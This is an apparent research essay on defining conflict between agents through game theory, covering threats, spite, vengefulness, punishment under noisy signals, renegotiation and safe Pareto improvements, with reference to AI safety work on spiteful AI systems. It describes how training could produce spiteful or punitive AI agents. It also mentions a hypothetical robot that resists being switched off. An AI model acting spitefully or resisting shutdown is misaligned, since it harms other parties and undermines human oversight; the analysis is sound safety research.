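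It doesn't help to apply the Pareto test to policies before anyone knows whether the attacker will attack. When the threat fails 5% of the time, the expected payoffs are −0.75 for the victim and −0.80 for the attacker. Both would be better off with guaranteed peace, so the policy is inefficient and fails the test. If the victim never retaliates, the expected payoffs are −10 and +4. That policy passes the test, even though its total expected loss is 6 rather than 1.55.

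A total-welfare test counts a loss whenever another outcome would have given a higher sum of payoffs. By this test, the loss is 6 in the unanswered attack and 31 in the answered one. The threat is worth making by the same test, at least when it fails only 5% of the time.

The two tests agree if the players can make side payments. The victim could pay the attacker 7 to stay away, leaving the victim with −7 and the attacker with +7. Both prefer that to −10 and +4, so the unanswered attack becomes Pareto-inefficient too. When payments are unrestricted and a unit is worth the same to whoever holds it, any outcome that wastes some of the total can be replaced by one that, with a suitable payment, leaves everyone better off. This is why the tests agree in the $100 example.

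But the payment here would be a ransom. The attacker might take the money and attack anyway, or other attackers might hear about it and make their own threats. If the attacker can be trusted to keep its word and the victim pays, the outcome is efficient, so it doesn't count as conflict under the definition. Many people would still call it coercion, which the Center on Long-Term Risk includes in its agenda among the failures of cooperation it hopes to prevent.

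The total-welfare test works only if payoffs to different agents can be compared. That may be fine if the payoffs are money, but it is much harder if they measure how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another. Under this test, some attacks also count as causing no loss. If the attacker gained 12 instead of 4, the total after an unanswered attack would be +2, even though the victim would still have lost 10.

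Sometimes we can avoid comparing payoffs across agents by asking what each would choose before knowing its role. Suppose each party is equally likely to be the attacker or the victim. Each can expect (−10 + 4)/2 = −3 with no retaliation and about −0.78 with the threat of it, so both would choose to have the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda uses a similar comparison in its definition of a social dilemma, which requires that 2R > T + S, where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, T from exploiting a cooperator, and S from being the exploited cooperator. In the running example this is 6 > 5, so each player does better under mutual cooperation than with a coin toss over who exploits whom. The argument is much weaker when one side is strong enough to know that it will always be the attacker.

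### Agents who would rather fight

Schelling also says a threat might fail because a few adversaries may prefer the fight to peace. His example is that threats can deter burglars who steal for money but not those who steal for fun. If an attacker attacks because it misunderstood the threat, both sides regret the result, and it is conflict under the definition. If it attacks because it enjoys battle more than peace, peace isn't an outcome that both sides prefer. This is Fearon's exception, so the same destruction may not be conflict if one side wanted it.

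One of Clifton's two extreme cases is pure spite, where an agent acts as though its aim were to minimise another agent's utility. Anything that makes the other agent better off is worse for the spiteful one, so no outcome could be better for both. Under this definition, B is in conflict with A if B reluctantly gives up 1 to make A lose 4 only to restore cooperation, but not if B does the same out of pure spite.

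Weaker spite can have the same effect if both sides have enough of it. Suppose that in Fearon's example, each state values an outcome at its own money minus s times the other's. When s is 0, both prefer to war any split that gives each more than $30. When s is 0.5, each has to get more than about $43, because each now dislikes what a settlement gives the other side. When s is 1, each cares only about the difference between the two amounts, and there is no split that both prefer to war. They can then destroy $40 between them by fighting, and no other outcome would be better for both by their own preferences.

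Clifton's other case is the unforgiving agent, which prefers endless punishment to any compromise. Suppose two such agents each insist on $60 of the $100. No split would satisfy both, so their war isn't conflict. Now suppose two ordinary agents each make a binding commitment to demand $60, unaware that the other is doing the same. They fight in the same way, but both would have preferred an even split, so their war is conflict. A war involving an unforgiving agent can also be conflict if the agent demands $60 from an ordinary agent who would rather take $40 than fight, because both prefer that split to war.

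On this view, enforcement that goes wrong counts as conflict because the agents wanted something better, while harm that an agent inflicts for its own sake may not count because the agent got what it wanted. Many people would expect nearly the opposite, which is a large part of the case for looking at motives instead.

Clifton considers the extreme cases unlikely on the face of it, and treats them as the far end of a range of preferences that make conflict more likely. Milder versions leave some settlements that both agents prefer to fighting, so the definition still applies. In the $100 example, if two states with an s of 0.5 go to war, they are in conflict because both would have preferred an even split.

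The Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the series also gives a more direct reply. Unless otherwise specified, it uses "conflict" to mean conflict that is "costly by our lights", such as wars that destroy resources we could have used to make things we value. Such wars will probably be costly by the AI systems' lights too, but they don't have to be. By this definition, the war between two spiteful states counts as conflict because an outside observer cares about the $40, even if neither state thinks peace would have been better.

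I think this reply works for spite, but it changes the definition a good deal.

If loss is judged by outside values, the definition no longer depends only on what the parties prefer, so someone has to say whose values count. An observer who counts the $40 as a loss will probably also count the 6 that disappears in an unanswered attack, even though the attacker is pleased with the result. This moves the definition towards a total-welfare test, which also requires weighing one party's gain against another's loss.

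The introduction separately defines "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the AI systems' human principals would endorse after suitable reflection. This definition is vague, as the introduction acknowledges, but it allows for enforcement that is conflict and that people still accept. For example, a government might approve of a system that commits itself to retaliating, knowing that the threat will fail one time in twenty and seriously harm both sides when it does. Each failure would still be conflict, but it would result from a decision the government had endorsed.

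## The view that the motive decides

Under the motive definition, a fine that B pays to impose on A is conflict if B does so because it wants A to be worse off, but not if B does so because it expects A to cooperate afterwards. A fight that both sides enjoy therefore counts as conflict, as most people would expect. To apply the definition, however, an observer has to find out what B wants.

### Wanting the harm itself

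The Center on Long-Term Risk's post *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The agent values the frustration for its own sake. The post's examples are agents that want to frustrate others in general, vengeful agents that want to harm those they think have wronged them or broken a norm, and agents that want to harm the members of a particular group.

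The post distinguishes vengefulness from deciding to punish norm violations for instrumental reasons. It also says it is fairly clear that developers should prevent AI systems from punishing out of a wish to harm the transgressor rather than to deter bad behaviour.

Spite towards a group can be hard to recognise. If B fines defectors from one group but not other defectors, each fine looks like enforcement, and only the pattern shows that B also cares which group a defector belongs to.

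Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, a later document from the same organisation, turns these ideas into things to measure. Punitiveness is a tendency to impose or recommend disproportionately large punishments for wrongdoers. This describes behaviour, so a punitive system need not want anyone to suffer. Spite and vengefulness are preferences. A system with such a preference chooses actions it believes will cause harm across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. Taylor defines vengefulness more narrowly than the post does, as spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it. A bystander who hates cheats and fines A for cheating B is vengeful under the post's definition but may be only spiteful under Taylor's.

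The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also separates motive from behaviour. It lists spite under an agent's basic motivational drivers, as an example of a "positional preference", which directly disvalues others' gains. It lists third-party sanctioning under normative behaviour, as support for established norms and institutions. An agent could have both properties or either one alone. The list does not classify properties as desirable or undesirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent.

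### How much spite it takes to pay the fee

The model of spite from the $100 example, with α in place of s, gives an agent the utility

u = own payoff − α × the other's payoff,

where α measures how much the agent dislikes the other's gains. A selfish agent has an α of 0 and an altruist has a negative one. Paying 1 to take 4 changes the agent's utility by −1 + 4α. With no future at stake, the agent therefore pays whenever α is more than 1/4. In general the threshold is the fee divided by the harm, so when harm is cheap, even mild spite is enough.

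A generally spiteful agent has the same positive α towards everyone and fines cooperators as readily as defectors, while a vengeful agent has a positive α only towards wrongdoers. Suppose a wrongdoer is a player who defected while the other cooperated. Suppose also that two players of the same kind meet for a single round and know each other's preferences.

| Both players are | What they do | Payoff to each |
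|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0) | Defect | 1 |
| Generally spiteful (α > 1/4 towards anyone) | Defect, then fine each other | −4 |
| Vengeful (α > 1/4 towards wrongdoers only) | Can both cooperate | 3 |

The vengeful players can cooperate because the fine makes it unprofitable to defect on a cooperator. (Mutual defection is still an equilibrium for them, as it is for selfish players.)

General spite also makes cooperation harder to sustain over many rounds. A spiteful player values mutual cooperation at only 3 − 3α a round, but it values defecting on a cooperator at the full 5, because the victim gets nothing. Without the fee, such a player cooperates with a grim-trigger opponent only if

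δ ≥ (2 + 3α)/(4 + α).

The lowest δ at which the player cooperates is 1/2 when α is 0 and about 0.78 when α is 1/2. When α is 1, no δ below 1 is high enough. A vengeful player has an α of 0 if nobody has wronged it, so it cooperates at a δ of 1/2, like a selfish player. If A defects against a vengeful player B, B's α towards A rises, so B must be more patient to return to cooperation under the same threat.

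Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, fitted a related model to how people play. Each player i has a fixed coefficient a_i, which is negative if the player is spiteful. Player i puts a weight of (a_i + λa_j)/(1 + λ) on player j's payoff, where λ measures how much i's attitude to j depends on what i believes about j's attitude to others.

Fixed spite, with λ at 0, could not explain the results of ultimatum games over $10, because players spiteful enough to reject unfair offers would have demanded more as proposers than they did. In Levine's equilibrium, some players in the middle group accept a demand for $7 and others reject it, so the group must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. This requires 3 + 7a = 0, or a = −3/7. A proposer with that much spite would expect a utility of 3.71 from demanding $7 and 3.43 from demanding $6, but the middle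 group demanded about $6.

With λ at 0.45, Levine's fitted population is 20% spiteful (a = −0.9), 52% "normal" (−0.22) and 28% altruistic (0.29). Converting these weights into α gives the following values, which can be compared with the threshold of 1/4 for paying the fee.

| Punisher's type | α towards a known altruist | α towards a stranger | α towards a known spiteful player |
|---|---|---|---|
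| Spiteful | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Altruistic | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0.08 |

The spiteful type would fine anyone, while the normal type would fine only someone it believed to be spiteful, which looks a lot like vengefulness. But players in this model respond to what the other person is like, not to the wrong itself. If a normal B thought A's defection was a mistake, it would not fine A, but it would fine a known spiteful player who had never harmed it. The estimates also come from small sums, and Levine considers the linear form unsuitable for large ones.

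*The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer 1993) distinguishes affections, which are stable goodwill or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which are responses to friendly or unfriendly acts. General spite is an affection in this sense, and vengefulness is a passion. Levine's normal type is somewhere in between, because its ill will depends on the other player's character, which it has to infer from that player's acts.

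### What the punisher intends

We often judge people's motives by asking whether they would still have acted if the act had made no difference to some outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) builds a formal definition of intention on this question, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops it further. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

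In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurance money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Suppose B is selfish, has a δ of 0.9, and fines A to restore cooperation that is worth 18 to B. If A were certain to cooperate anyway, B would keep its money, so B intends the cooperation. B would also keep its money if A were certain to lose 4 without B paying and that loss would restore cooperation, so B intends A's loss too. Ward and colleagues want this result from their definition because they think an agent who intends an end also intends the means. Their coffee-fetching robot intends to acquire the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it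 off before the coffee arrives.

So an enforcer and a spiteful agent both intend the harm. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the punisher would still do the harm if the other agent's cooperation were guaranteed. A selfish B would stop, but a B with an α of 1/2 would still harm A, because A's loss of 4 is worth 2 to B.

Punishers with both motives are harder to classify. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch. He wants both dead, and would plant the bomb for either death alone. If one death were guaranteed, he would still plant it to kill the other person, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. They instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if all of them were guaranteed. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

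This works less well when one outcome causes the other, as A's loss causes A's later cooperation. Suppose either revenge or the cooperation would be enough for B to pay the fee. Guaranteeing A's loss gives B both, so the smallest set contains only the loss, and B doesn't count as intending the cooperation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem with a student who studies for good grades and for the job they lead to. They solve it by adding the student's sense of accomplishment to the model as a separate outcome. The same solution for B would add its satisfaction at A's loss, and B would then count as intending both the satisfaction and the cooperation. Whether B was enforcing therefore depends partly on how the analyst describes the situation, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model.

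The agent's beliefs matter too. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't influence. If B is sure that A will never change and fines A anyway, B isn't trying to change A's behaviour, even if A does reform.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which infers that an agent intended an outcome if the agent changes its behaviour when someone guarantees that outcome. The two versions agree only for agents that always act optimally and change their behaviour only when they gain by it. Ward and colleagues use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to show how the behavioural version can go wrong. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the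 explosive. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence made the request look dangerous. Telling a punisher that its target will cooperate anyway could similarly change its behaviour for a reason unrelated to what it intended.

### When wanting revenge prevents the wrong

The main objection to the motive definition is that spite can itself enforce cooperation. In a single round, a selfish player's threat to pay the fee and punish isn't credible, but a vengeful player's is, because that player would rather pay than leave a wrong unpunished. Two vengeful players can therefore get 3 each in a single round, while two selfish players get 1 each.

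Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) are early works on how emotions can solve commitment problems of this kind. Reed and DeScioli's *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017) traces the idea to the game theory of credible threats. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which threats, beliefs and emotions interact, so that a threat can have a large effect where standard analysis predicts none.

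*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* offers some experimental support for this. Proposers in an ultimatum game read a threat from the responder while watching a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. They offered more to the angry face when the responder demanded 70% of the money, which made the threat hard to believe. The expression made no difference when the responder demanded an even split, a threat that was already credible.

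Spite can be both a commitment device and an intrinsic preference, because its usefulness can explain why an agent came to have the preference without being the agent's reason for acting. One reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's post pointed out that the two descriptions may seem contradictory, since if spite is useful, the agent would seem to be using it for something else. Economists model this with agents that pursue their own preferences, while natural selection or a similar process favours the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs. Selection can then produce an agent that wants revenge for its own sake, because agents like that did well.

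Selection may also favour spite that has nothing to do with cooperation. In a game of Chicken, two players claim the same resource. If both yield, they each get 2. If one insists and the other yields, they get 3 and 1. If both insist, they each get 0. A selfish player yields to an opponent who is certain to insist, since 1 is better than 0. A player with an α above 1/3 would rather get 0 than take 1 while the other gets 3, so it insists whatever the other does. A selfish opponent who knows this yields, and the spiteful player gets 3. Two spiteful players each get 0. Spite here serves as a commitment device for taking the larger share, even when the opponent has done nothing wrong.

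An agent's spite changes its opponents' behaviour only if they can observe its preferences, and the post cites work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showing that selection doesn't favour spiteful preferences when they can't. Hirshleifer similarly argues that emotional players can survive in competition with self-interested ones only if they gain materially, and not just in how they feel. An agent might also get the benefit of a vengeful temper by pretending to have one. Collins, in *Emotions*, quotes Richard Nixon describing his "Madman Theory", the idea that he could gain by making the North Vietnamese think he might do anything.

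A defender of the motive definition can reply that a vengeful disposition may enforce cooperation, while each act of revenge is still conflict. Suppose a vengeful A and a vengeful B cooperate for years, and then A defects by accident. B pays the fee because it wants A to suffer, so this is conflict, even though B's known willingness to pay it kept the two cooperating. I think this reply is coherent, but if a selfish B had paid the same fee to restore cooperation, the definition would count the act as cooperation. An act can therefore count as conflict even when it comes from the disposition that made cooperation possible, so we can't use the definition to judge whether we would be better off without that disposition.

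### How training could produce spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes four ways machine learning could select for spite. First, spite could serve as a commitment device if agents train together and learn that some opponents will accept large losses in a fight. Second, it could serve as a direct proxy for reward. If developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead of the others, an agent gains by giving up 1 point to take 4 from a rival, and may come to value the rival's loss for its own sake. Third, a system that imitates people could pick up spite from demonstrations by someone who often retaliates without benefiting. Fourth, a system could learn something reasonable in training and generalise it badly. The post suggests that human vengefulness may have developed this way, since people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

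The post's appendix considers a case where training settles on an equilibrium in which two agents cooperate under grim trigger, so neither ever has to punish. They would get the same 3 a round if their policy were instead to answer a defection with a single fine and then forgive it. Training based only on scores would therefore not favor the milder policy, and the harsh one could survive until the agents meet a real defection after deployment.

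This argument depends on the agents making almost no mistakes in training. If one of them defects by accident halfway through a game of 100 rounds, grim trigger lowers each agent's payoff by about 2 a round, or about 100 over the remaining 50 rounds. Under the milder policy, the accident lowers the defector's payoff by 2 and the victim's by 4, compared with mutual cooperation. Even occasional accidents would therefore make training strongly favor forgiveness, and agents that are still learning usually try things that don't work. The argument is only a toy example in the post, and it seems most worrying late in training, when defections have become very rare.

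An agent can punish harshly without being spiteful. It could hold to grim trigger only because it expects everyone else to do so, without wanting anyone to suffer. The post suggests that training might favour an intrinsic preference for punishing defectors because it is simpler than working out which punishments are useful. That may be true, but it is a separate assumption that the grim-trigger argument alone doesn't support.

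To block these routes, the post suggests that developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, remove games like Chicken from the training environments, or filter vengeful examples out of human feedback. Taylor also asks whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. If it does, some of the training meant to make agents safe to deploy could make them more dangerous opponents.

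### What the motive predicts

The best reason to care about motives is that they help predict what an agent will do once punishment can no longer deter. An enforcer and a vengeful agent may behave identically as long as every punishment might change someone's behaviour. If the wrongdoer can no longer respond, or the relationship is about to end, the enforcer no longer has a reason to punish, but the vengeful agent still has one.

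Deterrent and vengeful agents also differ in how much harm they want. An agent deterring a defection wants enough harm to make the defection unprofitable, and no more. In the α model, if each unit of harm lowers the agent's own payoff by 1/4 and α is above 1/4, a vengeful agent always wants more. Real preferences are probably not linear like this, but an agent that values harm for itself has no obvious stopping point, which matters a great deal if it becomes powerful enough to do harm at little loss to itself.

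In its post, the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preferences partly because it expects them to last, since agents generally act to preserve what they value. If so, reducing an AI system's spite early on could prevent harm much later, even if its developers fail to give it the goals they intended. The Center is unsure whether this is possible, because nobody knows how reliably a system's motives early in training shape its final goals.

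An agent can punish without spite even after punishment has become useless. If B has bound itself by a program to fine A after any defection, it will do so in the last round too, even if its α is 0. The post considers training AI systems to have "updateless" punishment policies. Such an agent carries out the punishments that it would have been best to commit to beforehand, even when they no longer help. This could deter in the same way as vengefulness without making the agent want the harm, although according to the post it would probably be difficult to achieve in practice. In a case that the policy covers, the updateless agent and the vengeful one might do the same thing. The vengeful agent is more worrying because its preference also applies in cases where nobody would have wanted a commitment.

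The predictive argument is a good reason to measure spite, but a weaker reason to define conflict by it. Doctors ask about smoking because it predicts lung disease, but they don't diagnose the disease by asking who smokes. An enforcer who misjudges its opponent can start a ruinous war with no spite on either side. Spite also need not lead to more destruction overall, and according to the post, its definition doesn't imply greater expected losses from conflict.

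### The risk of being too easy to exploit

If spite deters, removing it could leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose A and B are both vengeful, know this about each other, and cooperate in a single round. If B's developers remove its vengefulness and A finds out, A can defect without fear of the fine. B's best response is to defect as well, so B's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The post acknowledges this danger, in particular that AI systems which share human values to some extent might get worse deals from misaligned competitors if they seem less spiteful.

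Reducing spite is still moderately more likely to do good than harm, according to the post. Other agents may not know what determines an AI system's preferences, or they may have committed to a course of action before its spitefulness could influence them. In either case, making the system less spiteful wouldn't change the offers it gets. The post also argues that such changes would probably matter most when the system is misaligned anyway, when there is less reason to worry about how well it does in bargaining.

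The first part of this answer also weakens the case that spite is useful. Spite deters other agents only if they can see how spiteful a system is, so removing spite they can't see does little harm. Spite they can see may deter them, and removing it means replacing it with something else, such as a binding commitment to punish that they can check.

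## How much of the harm could be avoided without losing the cooperation

Nearly every punishment carried out is avoidable in one sense, since both players would have done better if nobody had defected or punished. The avoidable-loss definition uses this comparison. But a punisher can only choose whether to punish and how harshly, and its choice affects how often others will defect.

Even a very harsh threat can look good compared with no punishment at all, because two selfish players in the running example who never punish will defect in every round and get 1 each. But much of the harm that supports cooperation is unnecessary when the alternative is the mildest punishment that still deters.

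As in the earlier training example, severe punishment does no harm if players never make mistakes, but it does a lot of harm if they sometimes punish by mistake.

### One false alarm in twenty rounds

Suppose A and B have a δ of 0.95. In each round in which both cooperate, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which they mistake one player's cooperation for defection. Both see the same alarm, and a real defection always sets it off. Let V be the discounted value to each player of a cooperative round and everything after it, and let P be the value to each once an alarm has gone off. Then

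V = 3 + δ(0.95V + 0.05P).

Under grim trigger, an alarm leads to permanent mutual defection, so P = 1/(1 − δ) = 20 and

V = (3 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 20)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 3.95/0.0975 ≈ 40.5.

The average per round, (1 − δ)V, is 2.03. Without errors it would be 3. The first false alarm comes after 20 rounds on average, and cooperation has less than an 8% chance of lasting 50 rounds.

Now suppose that both players respond to an alarm by defecting for two rounds and then cooperate again. P becomes 1 + δ + δ²V, so

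V = (3 + 0.0475 × 1.95)/(1 − 0.9025 − 0.0475 × 0.9025) ≈ 56.6,

or 2.83 a round. This still deters, because a player who really defects gets 5 + δP ≈ 55.4, which is less than 56.6.

One round of mutual defection isn't enough to sustain cooperation. If both players kept cooperating, V would be about 58.2, but defecting would be worth about 58.5, because the defector gains 2 now and loses about 2 in the next round, which counts for slightly less.

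| Response to an alarm | Average per round if both keep cooperating | Deters real defection? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | No |
| Both defect for one round | 2.91 | No |
| Both defect for two rounds | 2.83 | Yes |
| Both defect forever | 2.03 | Yes |

Grim trigger therefore loses 0.97 a round compared with error-free cooperation, and punishing for only two rounds would avoid 0.80 of that loss. Grim trigger is still much better than never punishing, because players who expect no punishment would defect and get 1 a round.

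Even two rounds of defection is slightly more than necessary. Each player loses L = V − P from an alarm. The equation for V implies that the average loss per round is δ × 0.05 × L. A player has no reason to defect if δ × 0.95 × L ≥ 2, where 2 is the immediate gain from defecting. So L has to be at least 2.22, which makes the average loss at least 0.105. Two rounds give an L of about 3.57, and one round gives only 1.91.

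The players could get close to the minimum by rolling a die that both can see. After an alarm, they always defect for one round, and one time in five they defect for a second. This still deters defection, and it gives them 2.89 a round. Enforcement here requires the remaining loss of about 0.11, at least if both players lose equally from every alarm.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

In this example, neither player has a reason to defect, and each can work this out about the other, so both can be confident that any alarm is false. They punish anyway, because if they ignored alarms, defecting would become worthwhile and later alarms might be real.

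Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose firms try to keep prices high by limiting their output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others sell, so a low price could mean that demand is weak or that another firm has secretly sold more. When the price falls far enough, the firms start a price war that lasts for a fixed time. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war results from weak demand.

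Under the costly-harm and motive definitions, we would look for someone who did the harm and ask what they gave up to do it or why they did it. That helps less with these price wars, since nobody has done anything wrong or is angry. The important question is how much of the price war the cartel needs to keep its members cooperating.

The answer isn't always the mildest price war that deters, because the firms can also choose how much evidence to require. In the running example, suppose A and B decide to act only on stronger evidence, which wrongly accuses them in 1% of cooperative rounds but catches only 60% of real defections. If f is the rate of false alarms and d is the rate at which they catch real defections, a punishment that only just deters has an average loss of

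2f/(d − f).

With the original evidence, this is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. With the stronger evidence, it is 0.02/0.59, or about 0.034. Each punishment must now impose a loss of at least 3.6 on the players, up from 2.2, because a defector might escape punishment. But the players are punished so much less often that their total loss falls by two thirds.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied this trade-off for cartels in 1986. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a set of notes, quotes Pearce's later explanation that a milder punishment has to cover a larger range of signals, which are worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. The best cartel in their model therefore responds to each signal by either restarting its best equilibrium or beginning its worst one.

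Severe punishments can also be brief. Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) finds that the most effective punishments that treat all firms alike have two phases, a "stick" and then a "carrot". *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) quotes his description of the carrot as the most attractive collusion that the firms can credibly offer. A course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the firms accept the stick because holding back would only prolong it, which is also why Fudenberg and Maskin's two players accept their punishment. Abreu (1988) extends the approach to repeated games in general and shows that much of the complexity of possible punishment strategies is unnecessary.

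A and B could use the fee to punish defection. After a defection, both defect for one round and both pay to take 4 from the other, so each gets 1 − 1 − 4 = −4. Then they cooperate again. If either fails to carry out the punishment, they repeat the round. Without false alarms, a defector gains 2 and loses 7 in the next round, so the punishment deters defection when 7δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/7. Mutual defection alone can't deter players with a δ below 1/2, however long it lasts.

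With 5% false alarms and a δ of 0.4, players who use this stick average about 2.86 a round. At a δ of 0.95 they average 2.68, less than the 2.83 they could average by punishing with two rounds of mutual defection instead. So the stick is harsher than patient players need, but some impatient players could not cooperate if their only punishment were mutual defection.

### When both sides would rather forgive

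After an alarm, A and B face two rounds of mutual defection, in which each will lose about 3.6. Both would prefer to skip the punishment and go back to cooperating. If they can talk, one might suggest this, and the other has no reason to refuse. But if A expects B to agree every time, A can defect for a payoff of 5 whenever it likes and return to 3 in the next round. So A and B could avoid any single punishment, but always avoiding it would end the cooperation.

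Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that many standard threats are implausible because players who believe that cooperation is sustainable would have little reason to give it up after one of them cheated once. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out these threats, since it requires only that no player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, and here the players would abandon it together.

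Farrell and Maskin's "Renegotiation in Repeated Games" proposes that a credible equilibrium should be at least "weakly renegotiation-proof", meaning that no continuation it prescribes, on or off the equilibrium path, is worse for both players than another it prescribes. Grim trigger fails because it prescribes permanent defection after some histories and permanent cooperation, which is better for both players, after others. An equilibrium in which both players defect in every round, whatever happens, passes because it prescribes only one continuation.

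Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only constant mutual defection would survive this kind of test in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme 1986, published 1989) disproved this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows, using punishments that benefit the punisher.

In the running example, B could punish A for defecting by defecting in the next round while A has to cooperate, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. Then both cooperate again. If A refuses to cooperate during its punishment, the punishment starts over.

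If A defects, it gets 5 and then 0 over the two rounds, instead of 3 and then 3. Cooperation is at least as good for A when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Once the punishment starts, A can accept 0 now and get 3 next round, or defect for 1 now and get 0 next round. It accepts if 3δ ≥ 1, which holds whenever δ ≥ 2/3. B gets 5 during the punishment instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive A early.

No other outcome would be better for both players than payoffs of 0 and 5, so the punishment is never Pareto-inefficient once it starts. Under the avoidable-loss definition with a Pareto test, there is therefore no conflict, even though a real punishment has taken place. The punishment does lower the round's total payoff from 6 to 5, which would be a loss under a total-welfare test.

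The answer changes if we include the defection itself. With a δ of 0.9, the two rounds together are worth 5 to A and 4.5 to B, while two rounds of cooperation would have been worth 5.7 to each. Both players lose by taking turns exploiting each other instead of cooperating, although neither round on its own could have been better for both.

This punishment also reduces the damage from false alarms. Suppose each player is equally likely to be falsely accused, and both can see who it is. With a δ of 0.95 and a 5% chance of an alarm, they average about 2.98 a round, compared with 2.83 when the punishment is two rounds of mutual defection. Most of what the accused player loses now goes to the other player.

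But one-sided punishment gives B a reason to make A's cooperation look like defection, since B gains about 2 each time. Under mutual defection, such a false alarm hurts B as much as A, so B has no reason to cause one. Some of the harm that one-sided punishment avoids may therefore be useful if players can manipulate the evidence.

Many other games allow punishments that satisfy both sides' incentives. Farrell and Maskin's general condition for punishing A requires a pair of moves that gives B at least as much as the agreement does and leaves A with less than the agreement, even if A makes its best reply to B's move. In their model of two firms that compete on price, an efficient collusive agreement can meet the condition only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits or more.

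In some games no cooperative agreement can survive renegotiation. One of Farrell and Maskin's examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Playing at random gives each player an average of 1/3. Taking turns to win would give each 1/2, and patient players could sustain this by threatening to go back to random play. But going back would hurt both players, so they would agree to overlook a deviation. Farrell and Maskin prove that no payoff better than 1/3 each can survive renegotiation in this game. To do better, the players need a threat that would hurt them both, and they must be unable to agree to drop it when the time comes to carry it out.

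It is also unclear how freely players can renegotiate. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes finding a satisfactory account of renegotiation as a longstanding challenge. Players could discourage proposals to forgive by moving to an arrangement that is worse for whoever makes the proposal and better for whoever refuses it. Then neither might suggest forgiveness, even if both would gain from it.

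### Threats that cost less when they fail

Forgiveness reduces the harm from a punishment but also weakens the threat. A "safe Pareto improvement", an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022, is meant to reduce the harm without weakening the threat. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as under their original strategies, whatever those were. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the rough idea as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. One example is accepting the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

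A surrogate goal is another example. Suppose B has committed to giving up 1 unit of payoff to reduce A's payoff by 4 if A defects. A's developers could build an agent that also cares about some worthless tokens, and dislikes losing all of them slightly more than losing 4 units of payoff. If B can destroy the tokens by giving up only 0.9, B would rather threaten the tokens, because it loses less and the threat works just as well. A's agent then cooperates as often as before. If it defects and B carries out the threat, B loses 0.9 and A's developers lose nothing they originally cared about. Under the old threat, the two sides would have lost 5 in total.

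*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. U(p) denotes the players' payoffs when they use the programs p. A transformation f is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every possible p, with at least one player strictly better off for some p.

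Adding a renegotiation step to each player's original program produces such a transformation. If the original programs would lead to an inefficient outcome, the new programs check whether both players propose the same improvement. If so, the new programs carry it out. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have.

In one example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first assistant a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1, and slot 2 does the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Each assistant might insist on its own favourite because it expects the other to give way. With a renegotiation step, they can still make the same demands but agree to use slot 3 if the demands clash.

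DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1, so the players avoid getting 0. But slot 3 isn't efficient, since slot 1 is better for the first player and no worse for the second. The guarantee limits the damage from the clash but may leave some avoidable loss.

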